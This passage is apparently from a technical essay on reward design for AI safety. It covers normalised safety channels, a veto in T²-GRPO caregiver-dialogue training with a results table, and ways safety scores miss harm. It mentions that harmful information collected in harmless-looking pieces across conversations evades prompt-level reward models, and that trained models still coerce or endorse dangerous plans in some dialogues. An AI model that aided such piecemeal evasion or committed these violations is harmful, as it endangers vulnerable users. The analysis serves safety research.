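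Suppose the model produces ten dialogues from the same starting situation and one contains a safety violation. After normalisation, that dialogue scores −3 on the safety channel. If it is one standard deviation above average on each of the other four channels, its total is +1, and training makes it more likely. The penalty shrinks as violations become more common. If five of the ten dialogues contain violations, each of those five scores −1 on safety, and if all ten do, each scores 0.

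T²-GRPO replaces the safety channel with a veto. An AI judge checks each dialogue for four kinds of violation: agreeing with a patient's dangerous plan, proposing something harmful, permitting something unsafe, and coercing a patient who is already distressed. A dialogue with any of these gets an advantage of −16 in place of its credit from the other five channels. Those channels use ranks from −1 to 1, so a dialogue without a violation cannot fall below −5. Good performance on the other channels cannot make up for a violation, and the penalty stays the same however many dialogues contain one.

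The table shows the effect of the veto with and without the method's two other changes, which are using ranks and giving feedback after every turn on how the patient is reacting.

| Version | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Dialogues with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with the two other changes | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| All three changes | 0.82 | 2.1% |

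The veto alone made the model slightly worse at its job, but it caused no measurable decline when combined with better feedback. Song and colleagues did not test a much heavier weight on GDPO's safety channel, which might have had a similar effect. They call the veto a hard constraint, but it is enforced only during training. The finished model can still commit violations, and it did so in about one dialogue in fifty.

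### Harm that the safety score misses

Suppose the judge overlooks the danger in response A and gives it a safety score of 1. A then has the highest possible score on both objectives. The sum, the product, the average limit, the threshold, lexicographic priority and the veto all allow A and prefer it to B and C. The danger is missing from the scores, just as the safety checks were missing from the household robot's reward.

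The reward scores can differ widely from actual helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's two reward models score only the prompt and the final response, so they would not detect a user who collected harmful information in harmless-looking pieces across separate conversations. The safety score also depends on the content policy. When OpenAI introduced safe-completions, it revised its rules on illicit behaviour. The old rules required the model to refuse anything that came too close to advice for wrongdoing. The new rules judge a response by whether it would make harm materially easier, and they allow, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves work. That overview now counts as safe, although it is as useful to a thief as it was under the old rules.

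Judges can also disagree about the same definition. Song and colleagues had two AI models from different companies check 2,000 dialogues by the finished caregiver model for the four kinds of violation. The two disagreed on only 47, mostly about whether a caregiver was being firm or coercive, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.87 after correcting for chance. If both figures are right, each judge must have found violations in roughly 10% of the dialogues, compared with 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge in the main test.
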